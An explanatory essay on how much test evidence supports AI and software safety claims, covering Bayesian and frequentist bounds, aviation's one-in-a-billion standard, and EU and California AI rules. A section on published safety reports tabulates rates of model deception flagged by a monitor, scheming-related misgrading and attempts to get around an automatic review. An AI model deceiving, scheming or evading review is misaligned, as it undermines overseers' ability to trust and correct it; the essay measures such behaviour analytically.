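Kalra and Paddock calculated that showing self-driving cars are no deadlier than human drivers would take 275 million miles without a death. Zhao and colleagues apply the method to the same case. An assessor who is already 90% sure that the cars are 100 times safer than people needs only 69 million miles, while one who is 10% sure needs 476 million. Being conservative therefore doesn't always mean testing for longer, but the shorter test is justified only if the assessor has good grounds for being 90% sure.

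Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, measured how much a full uniform prior contributes to a reliability claim. Under that prior, 4,602 failure-free demands give a 99% chance that the next 46 will also be failure-free. They then kept only the probabilities that the prior gives to three ranges of failure rate, and assumed the worst about everything else. Supporting the same claim then required between 39,294 and 46,861 failure-free demands, depending on where they drew the ranges. Most of the apparent evidence had come from the shape of the prior, which few assessors could defend.

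The worst prior also depends on the question. For the next million responses, the worst case for an assistant that might be perfect is a rate of about 11 in a million, well within the 0.2% threshold. An evaluator who reused that prior to judge compliance would conclude that the assistant certainly complies. Zhao and colleagues warn that reusing a worst-case prior in this way always makes the result too optimistic.

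Zhao and colleagues suggest basing θ on the share of similar systems, checked in similar ways, that turned out to be as safe as intended. Strigini and Povyakalo doubt that experts can estimate such figures by intuition. People judge probabilities well when they make many predictions and soon learn the results, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do, but assessors of critical software seldom get that feedback. A company that monitors its released models could collect some of this feedback, though its next model might differ in ways that matter.

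Developers can also limit how far ahead they need to predict. Suppose an assessor gives an assistant a 50% chance of being perfect. After 2,000 clean responses, the worst-case probability that the next 2,000 are clean is 83%, but for the next million it is barely above 50%. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", which ties each stage of a vehicle's release to such predictions. Early stages are small, and safe operation in each stage justifies a larger one next.

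A single failure drops the probability of perfection to zero, and an assessor with no other beliefs then has to assume the worst about the failure rate. Strigini and Povyakalo consider that a strength, since when a supposedly faultless product fails, engineers normally withdraw it and look for the cause.

### The frequentist objection

Frequentist statisticians use probability only for how often something happens in repeated trials. They argue that this assistant's unsafe rate either exceeds 0.2% or doesn't, so a "1.8% probability" that it does only describes somebody's opinion. They also worry that this probability depends on what people believed before the test. A developer who was 90% sure that her model's rate was at most 0.01% would report a 99.8% probability of compliance, while a sceptic who was 1% sure would report 31% from the same data. The 5% limit on false passes holds for every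 violating model whatever anyone believes, so a regulator can impose it on developers she doesn't trust.

Bayesians reply that a decision about this assistant requires the probability that it is safe. In the example with 1,000 candidates, most of the certified models were unsafe even though the error limit held. Someone who releases every model that passes is assuming that safe candidates are reasonably common, even if she has never written down a prior.

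Frequentists would accept the 69% in that example because the share of unsafe candidates is a frequency someone could count. The dispute is about cases with no such count. An assistant from a new training run might belong with the company's earlier models, with all models of its size, or with no existing model, and each choice gives a different base rate.

A regulator can rely on the 5% limit instead of choosing a prior, but a company deciding whether to release one model has to choose one. The company can at least publish how pessimistic a prior would have to be to reverse its decision.

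### Bernoulli's moral certainty

The question of how close to certainty is close enough is older than statistics. In *The Art of Conjecturing* (1713), Jacob Bernoulli called something *morally certain* if its probability is so close to complete certainty that nobody can perceive the difference. He argued that people have to treat moral certainty as if it were absolute, because complete certainty is rarely available. He wanted magistrates to fix the level, perhaps at 99/100 or 999/1000, so that judges could not favour one side.

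The evaluator's 2,000 harmless responses would not meet either standard for a threshold of 0.2%. She would need 2,301 for an error probability of 1/100 and 3,451 for 1/1000. *The History of Moral Certainty as the Pre-History of Typicality* (2023) notes that Bernoulli did not regard such standards as valid in all circumstances.

Bernoulli also proved an early form of the law of large numbers, which shows that enough observations can provide moral certainty. Suppose an urn holds 3,000 white tokens and 2,000 black ones, and someone repeatedly draws a token, notes its colour and puts it back. How many draws make it at least 1,000 times more likely that the observed share of white tokens falls between 29/50 and 31/50 than outside that range?

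His method handles each end of the range separately and takes the larger answer. For the end that needs more draws, he finds the smallest whole number m for which

(21/20)^m ≥ 1,000 × 29

which is 211. The number of draws is then

50m + 1,500(m − 1)/21 = 10,550 + 15,000 = 25,550

A modern approximation gives about 6,500 observations, so Jacob's inequalities were very cautious. *A Tricentenary history of the Law of Large Numbers* (2013) contrasts his approach, which fixed the precision and worked out the number of observations, with that of his nephew Nicolaus, who did the reverse. Evaluators still do both when they calculate the minimum of 1,497 prompts for a chosen threshold and the 0.15% bound from a fixed number of prompts.

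The calculation predicts the draws from an urn whose contents are known, whereas an evaluator wants to infer the contents from the draws. That inference takes an extra step, and frequentists and Bayesians disagree about what the step should be.

The philosopher Leibniz raised a broader doubt in letters to Bernoulli. According to the introduction to *Translations from James Bernoulli*, he argued against any method of learning the characteristics of an infinite population from a finite sample. He argued, in part, that new diseases keep appearing, so past deaths are an unreliable guide to future ones. Bernoulli answered that people would then have to make new observations, as they would if someone changed the tokens in the urn. Sheynin (2018), in *Theory of Probability. A Historical Essay*, finds Leibniz's arguments "hardly convincing", but Bernoulli's answer concedes that old observations can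 go out of date.

### Hume's problem and random sampling

David Hume turned this kind of doubt into a general problem in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) and *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748). Any inference from observed cases to unobserved ones assumes that the unobserved cases are similar. We can't prove this by logic, because supposing that nature changes tomorrow involves no contradiction. We can't prove it from experience either, because arguing that the future will resemble the past since it has so far already assumes that unobserved cases resemble observed ones.

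Random sampling avoids part of the problem. Suppose a company has logs of ten million conversations from last month, and the evaluator picks 2,000 of them at random. She doesn't have to assume that the conversations resemble each other, only that her method gives each one the same chance of being picked. The confidence bound follows from that, even if the harmful conversations are unlike all the rest.

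But nobody can draw a random sample from next month's conversations. To apply the bound to them, she has to assume that users and the assistant will keep behaving much as before, and no calculation on last month's data can justify that assumption. A Bayesian has the same problem, because her formula for the next million responses assumes that p stays the same. She could allow for change in her prior, but she would have to decide how likely change is.

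### Who decides how much evidence is enough

The American philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that even a purely scientific conclusion depends on values. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, people rightly demand much stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective.

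The choice of δ is a judgement of this kind, and simple arithmetic makes it visible. Suppose that releasing a violating model is R times as bad as withholding a compliant one. If q is the probability that the model violates the threshold, release has the lower expected cost when

qR < 1 − q

With the uniform prior's q of 1.8%, this means releasing the model if R is below about 54. With the q of 69% from the 1,000 candidates, it means releasing the model only if R is below about 0.45, which means withholding a good model must be more than twice as bad as releasing a bad one. Once someone has chosen a prior, they can calculate q statistically, but not R.

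Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses. They can report probabilities and leave the decisions to others. He pointed out that one hypothesis may matter to decisions with different stakes. A batch of polio vaccine might be safe enough to give to monkeys but not to children, so no single verdict on whether it is free of live virus would suit both uses. Likewise, a 98% probability that an assistant meets its threshold might be high enough for recommending films but too low for advising on medicines.

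Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 98% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 98%, and must have judged the evidence for that to be sufficient. Jeffrey answered that having a degree of belief is different from accepting a statement about it. He seems right on that point, but his answer doesn't address other ways that values enter an evaluation. Before an evaluator can report any probability, somebody has to decide which responses count as harmful and how much to spend looking for them.

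Another difficulty for Jeffrey's proposal is that the same data can give a probability of compliance of 98% or 31%, depending on the prior. An evaluator can partly avoid this problem by reporting that she found no failures in 2,000 independent prompts and describing how she chose them, which gives readers enough to update their own priors. A regulator must still decide from those results whether to grant permission, and for that she needs a cut-off that someone has chosen.

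## Thresholds and error rates in regulation and published safety reports

Aviation regulators decided decades ago that a failure that would kill several people and probably destroy an airliner should happen no more than about once in a billion (10^9) flight hours. Testing can't confirm a rate that low for software, so regulators accept aircraft software on evidence of how engineers developed it. The EU's AI rules call for developers to set thresholds but let them choose the numbers. Levy and Perl have proposed that an authority should set the number for AI systems, as in aviation, but their test would need about 2.3 × 10^18 samples to certify that a system meets the aviation limit.

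### Where one in a billion comes from

The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, links the acceptable probability of a failure to its severity.

| Severity | Typical effect | Acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 10^−3 or less |
| Major | Distress and possibly injuries | About 10^−5 or less |
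| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 10^−7 or less |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 10^−9 or less |

The last figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that faults in aircraft systems caused 10% of them. Concorde's systems therefore had to cause fewer than one severe accident in 10 million hours. Checking that total hazard by hazard proved impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share, 10^−9 per flight hour. The figure therefore rests on two rough estimates. An aircraft with 1,000 such failures, each exactly at the limit, would have ten times the allowed total rate.

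For hardware, engineers can reach 10^−9 by multiplying larger probabilities. In one of the FAA's examples, a backup has a hidden fault no more than a thousandth of the time, and the part it backs up fails once in a million hours, so they fail together about once in a billion hours. Testers could realistically check each of the first two rates. The multiplication assumes that the faults are independent, so the FAA expects manufacturers to look for common causes, such as a fire that damages both parts.

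A design must do more than meet the 10^−9 threshold on paper. With narrow exceptions, no single failure is allowed to cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is. The design also falls short if experience suggests that the failure can happen.

### Why aircraft software has no measured failure rate

Multiplying failure probabilities works badly for software, because separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs. The FAA also accepts that a complex system may have more states than anyone can list, or need more tests than anyone can run. In these cases manufacturers can rely on *development assurance*, which is evidence that they looked for and corrected errors in the requirements, design and code. Engineers who follow DO-178, the usual standard for software, trace each requirement to the code that implements it, write tests from the requirements, and check that those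 tests exercise the program's branches.

Developers have to meet more objectives when the possible failure is more serious. In *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, Rushby lists the number of objectives for each level in an earlier edition, DO-178B, alongside the corresponding failure probability.

| Software level | Objectives | Associated failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| D | 28 | 10^−3 |
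| C | 57 | 10^−5 |
| B | 65 | 10^−7 |
| A | 66 | 10^−9 |

Going from level B to level A makes the target a hundred times stricter but adds only one objective, though more of the checking has to be independent. Rushby calls the missing link between objectives and probabilities a conundrum. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022), the current edition of the standard, DO-178C, includes a warning that a software level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate". The standard also doesn't state explicitly why meeting its objectives should make software safe. NASA researchers later reconstructed that argument in a report for the FAA.

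The process nevertheless seems to work. Levy and Perl report that no commercial aircraft has crashed because software certified under DO-178 failed, but that claim depends on what counts as a software failure. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the flight-control software pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor, broadly as its requirements specified. Rushby, speaking before those crashes, counted one accident probably due to software and many lesser incidents, all caused by flawed requirements.

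He offers two explanations for the good record. Both start from the fact that a program can fail only if it contains a fault, so

P(failure) ≤ P(the program is faulty) × P(failure, if it is faulty)

The first explanation is that DO-178 alone brings the chance of a dangerous fault below 10^−9. The second is that the true failure rate is nearer 10^−7, with DO-178 contributing a factor of 10^−4 and the rest coming from extensive testing of the whole aircraft, for which manufacturers take no formal credit. Rushby says he doesn't know which is right. This makes the aviation process hard to copy, because an AI developer who adopted DO-178 without the flight testing might leave out a step that the low failure rate depends on.

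A more basic obstacle is that DO-178 depends on reading the code, while Levy and Perl point out that a neural network's safety-relevant behaviour is spread across learned weights that are hard to inspect in this way. Nobody can trace the requirement "refuse to help with explosives" to particular weights the way an engineer traces a requirement to lines of code.

Some industries do accept statistical evidence for software. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, has an annex that lists how much failure-free operation is needed to support each claimed failure rate. For 10^−9 dangerous failures per hour, it requires 4.6 billion hours at 99% confidence, or 3 billion at 95%. For a system that acts only when called on and may fail once in 10,000 demands, it requires 46,000 demands at 99%. Rushby puts the practical limit of random testing at about that level, and says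 that reaching it for British nuclear protection systems is very expensive. A threshold of 0.2% is 20 times higher, well within the range that random testing can check.

### What AI law requires

*Article 9* of the EU's AI Act (European Commission text, consolidated to July 2026) requires providers to test high-risk systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable". The article gives no figure for the thresholds or the acceptable risk, and no confidence level. A provider could choose a threshold of 0.2%, run 200 prompts without a failure and report that the system met it, although the 95% upper bound on the failure rate from such a test is 1.5%.

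General-purpose models have separate rules. The best-known threshold in these rules is 10^25 floating-point operations of training computation, above which a developer takes on extra duties. It doesn't limit how much harm a model may do.

Developers of those models can show compliance by following the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The code is voluntary, but CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, thinks it may indicate what the rest of the world will come to expect. Signatories agree to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control, either as a percentage or in a word like "moderate". They then define measurable risk tiers, add a safety margin, and go ahead only if they find the risk acceptable. The measures on estimating and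 accepting risk contain no numerical limit or confidence level.

The safety margin partly serves the same purpose as the allowance in an upper confidence bound, but it also has to cover the possibility that tests failed to bring out a model's full abilities or that users get around its safeguards. The sample size and δ determine the allowance, whereas the developer chooses the margin and justifies it to the EU's AI Office. Two developers with identical test results could therefore choose different margins and reach opposite decisions.

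Developers also have to send the AI Office at least five random examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if it asks. These examples help an official see what a test was like, but five are little use for checking a failure rate, since a model that failed 20% of the time would still produce five examples without a failure about a third of the time.

The code bases its tiers on capabilities, and for the gravest risks it is hard to see an alternative. An evaluator can sample how often a model answers questions about dangerous pathogens, but not how often somebody uses the answers in an attack. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* observes that developers typically compare test results with capability thresholds and don't estimate the actual risk. It describes an advantage of making developers set the tiers beforehand, which is that they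 can't decide what is tolerable at the moment of release.

California's SB 53, signed in 2025, also leaves the thresholds to developers, but requires large developers to publish how they define and assess the ones they use for catastrophic risk. The statute quantifies the size of a catastrophe (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident) but describes its likelihood only as a "foreseeable and material risk". Levy and Perl found that China's regulations and NIST's voluntary risk framework also don't quantify likelihood.

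### Rates in published safety reports

Developers publish many of their test results in *system cards*, the safety reports that accompany new models. Reichherzer and colleagues cite two of these cards and a research study, all concerning OpenAI models, as examples of measuring rare failures by counting. They quote the figures without intervals. The last column of the table adds the 95% upper bound, assuming independent samples.

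| Model and behaviour | Samples | Reported result | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, responses that a monitor flagged as deceptive | 100,000 | 0.17% | 0.19% |
| o4-mini after training against scheming, misgrading | 2,800 | None | 0.11% |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026), attempts to get around an automatic review | Not quoted | 0.0% | Can't be computed |

The o1 sample is large enough that the upper bound is only slightly above the reported rate and would just meet a 0.2% threshold. However, the bound covers only the rate at which the monitor flags responses to synthetic prompts. If the monitor missed more than about 3% of deceptive responses, the upper bound on the rate of deception would exceed 0.2%.

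Schoen and colleagues (2025) reported the o4-mini result. Zero failures in 2,800 runs supports a smaller upper limit on the failure rate than the o1 figure does, even though the sample is 36 times smaller. The evidence would be much weaker if the runs repeated a small number of scenarios.

The 0.0% reported for GPT-6 Astra means little without a sample size. Zero attempts in 500 samples would give an upper bound of 0.6%, while zero in 50,000 would give 0.006%. Four attempts in 10,000 would also round to 0.0%, with an upper bound of 0.09%. According to the card, the model made no attempts at all, which rules out rounding but still doesn't give a bound.

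### Levy and Perl's certification scheme

Levy and Perl want to replace the developer's judgement with a two-stage procedure. In the first stage, a public authority fixes the threshold τ and the *input domain*, which is the range of conditions in which the system must keep working. They compare this to setting a speed limit, where society accepts the accidents that still happen below the limit because people also want to travel.

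In the second stage, the developer runs a statistical test. For an emergency braking system that has to recognise pedestrians, it goes as follows:

1. Draw images of pedestrians that the system classifies correctly.
2. Make many random variations of each image within the domain, for example by adding glare, and record the highest confidence that the network gives to any wrong answer.
3. Check whether these scores follow a normal distribution. If they don't, rescale them and check again.
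4. Use the fitted normal curve to calculate how often a variation would cause a mistake.
5. Average the results over all the images and add an allowance from Hoeffding's inequality. Certify the system if the total is at most τ.

The developer can divide τ among conditions, weighting each by how common it is. Suppose glare affects 5% of driving and a scratched lens 1%, while sensor noise is always present. Failure rates of 10^−8 in glare, 2 × 10^−8 with a scratched lens and 3 × 10^−10 from noise would then give a weighted total of exactly 10^−9. If driving conditions move outside the certified domain, a monitor in the car can trigger a fallback, such as a cautious stop.

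Levy and Perl present the braking system as a proof of concept and report no measurements from it. They use the aviation threshold of 10^−9 and mention 99% confidence, noting that Hoeffding's inequality lets the developer calculate the sample size in advance. They don't do the calculation. Even if the measured failure rate is zero, the developer needs

n ≥ ln(1/δ)/(2τ²) = 4.605/(2 × 10^−18) ≈ 2.3 × 10^18

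If the developer only counted failures and found none, the exact binomial bound would require 4.6 × 10^9 samples, the same figure as in the IEC annex. At a million images a second, the binomial test would take 77 minutes and the Hoeffding test about 73,000 years. Levy and Perl acknowledge that Hoeffding's bound is conservative and could lead developers to abandon systems that are safe enough, but at this threshold no system would pass the Hoeffding test.

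The 77-minute estimate is too low because the threshold is per hour of operation, while the test measures mistakes per image. A camera that takes 30 images a second takes 108,000 an hour. If any one mistake could cause a failure, the rate per image would have to be about 10^−14, and the binomial test would need 5 × 10^14 images, or roughly 16 years at the same speed. A real braking system combines successive images, so a single mistake is less likely to cause a failure, but someone would have to calculate how much less likely.

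The normality assumption is a greater weakness. On a normal curve, a probability of 10^−9 corresponds to a score six standard deviations above the mean. A sample of 1,000 variations typically reaches only a little beyond three, so the check in step 3 barely tests the part of the curve that step 4 relies on. Suppose the system always fails at one narrow angle of glare that occurs in one variation in 100,000. A sample of 1,000 would miss it 99% of the time, and the fitted curve could still give a failure probability of 10^−9, which is 10,000 times too low. Levy and Perl acknowledge that sampling may miss a small catastrophic region and lead to an unsafe system being certified.

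For language models, the normality assumption often fails. When researchers introduced random typing errors into text, the scores frequently failed the normality check even after rescaling. The method's estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of the exact answers in the cases the researchers could check by brute force. An error of that size is small for an estimate near 94%, but it is almost as large as the 0.2% threshold.

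When the check fails, Levy and Perl suggest narrowing the domain until the scores look normal and disclosing which conditions the certificate leaves out. This is hard to reconcile with the first stage, where an authority fixes the domain beforehand so that the developer cannot choose it after seeing the results.

Step 1 also omits the errors that the system makes without any glare or noise, because the test starts from images that the system already classifies correctly. A system that missed 1% of pedestrians in perfect conditions could still receive a certificate.

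The first stage would work just as well with a simpler test. An authority could set a threshold of 0.2% and a 1% error probability, and specify how to draw the prompts. Under the exact binomial bound, the developer would then need only 2,301 responses, all harmless, and would not have to assume a normal distribution.

### Do numerical thresholds help?

Levy and Perl argue for a number partly on grounds of honesty. Whoever approves a system accepts some rate of failure, and a published figure lets the people affected see that rate and object. A number also makes the claim testable in a way that records of procedures and responsible officers are not, because anyone with access to the system can repeat the test and perhaps refute the certificate.

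They add that benchmark scores are a poor substitute, citing work by Stanovsky and colleagues in which small changes in the formatting of harmful requests made leading language models switch between refusing and complying 5–20% of the time. This result supports having an authority specify the domain at least as much as having it specify the threshold, because a limit of 0.2% would mean little if the developer could choose the most favourable formatting.

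Daniels and Tudor, two software safety engineers, think that failure rates for software give false confidence. The usual formulas assume that a program has the same chance of failing every time it runs. In one of their examples, a program mishandles 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it runs for 35,040 hours without a fault, then fails on 29 February 2020. Based on those fault-free hours, the rule of three would give an upper limit on the failure rate of about 0.009% of hours. Over a full four-year cycle, the program fails in 0.07% of hours, about eight times that limit. The formula goes wrong because consecutive hours are not independent samples of the calendar.

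They also object to adding up test time from many copies. A million copies that each run for an hour provide a million hours of data, but they don't show that any copy will work for two hours. The result also applies only to the version tested, used in the same way, so testing has to start again after each update.

Rushby defends failure rates by arguing that a given fault always causes a failure in the same circumstances, but those circumstances arise unpredictably, so it makes sense to ask how often a program will encounter them. Daniels and Tudor would answer that nobody knows the circumstances well enough. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether testers can reproduce the conditions of use, and that varies by system.

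A chatbot that starts each conversation afresh fits Rushby's description fairly well, because evaluators can draw prompts at random from recent traffic and one conversation doesn't affect the next. An agent that works for weeks and keeps a memory is closer to the program with the calendar fault. What it does on the twentieth day may depend on everything before it, so a million one-hour tests would provide little evidence about its behavior that day.

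The FAA's practice lies between the two positions. The agency keeps the 10^−9 figure but generally doesn't accept a calculation alone as sufficient, because the analysis is too uncertain. It uses the figure only for hazards that engineers can control statistically, and doesn't present it as a forecast of how many aircraft will crash.
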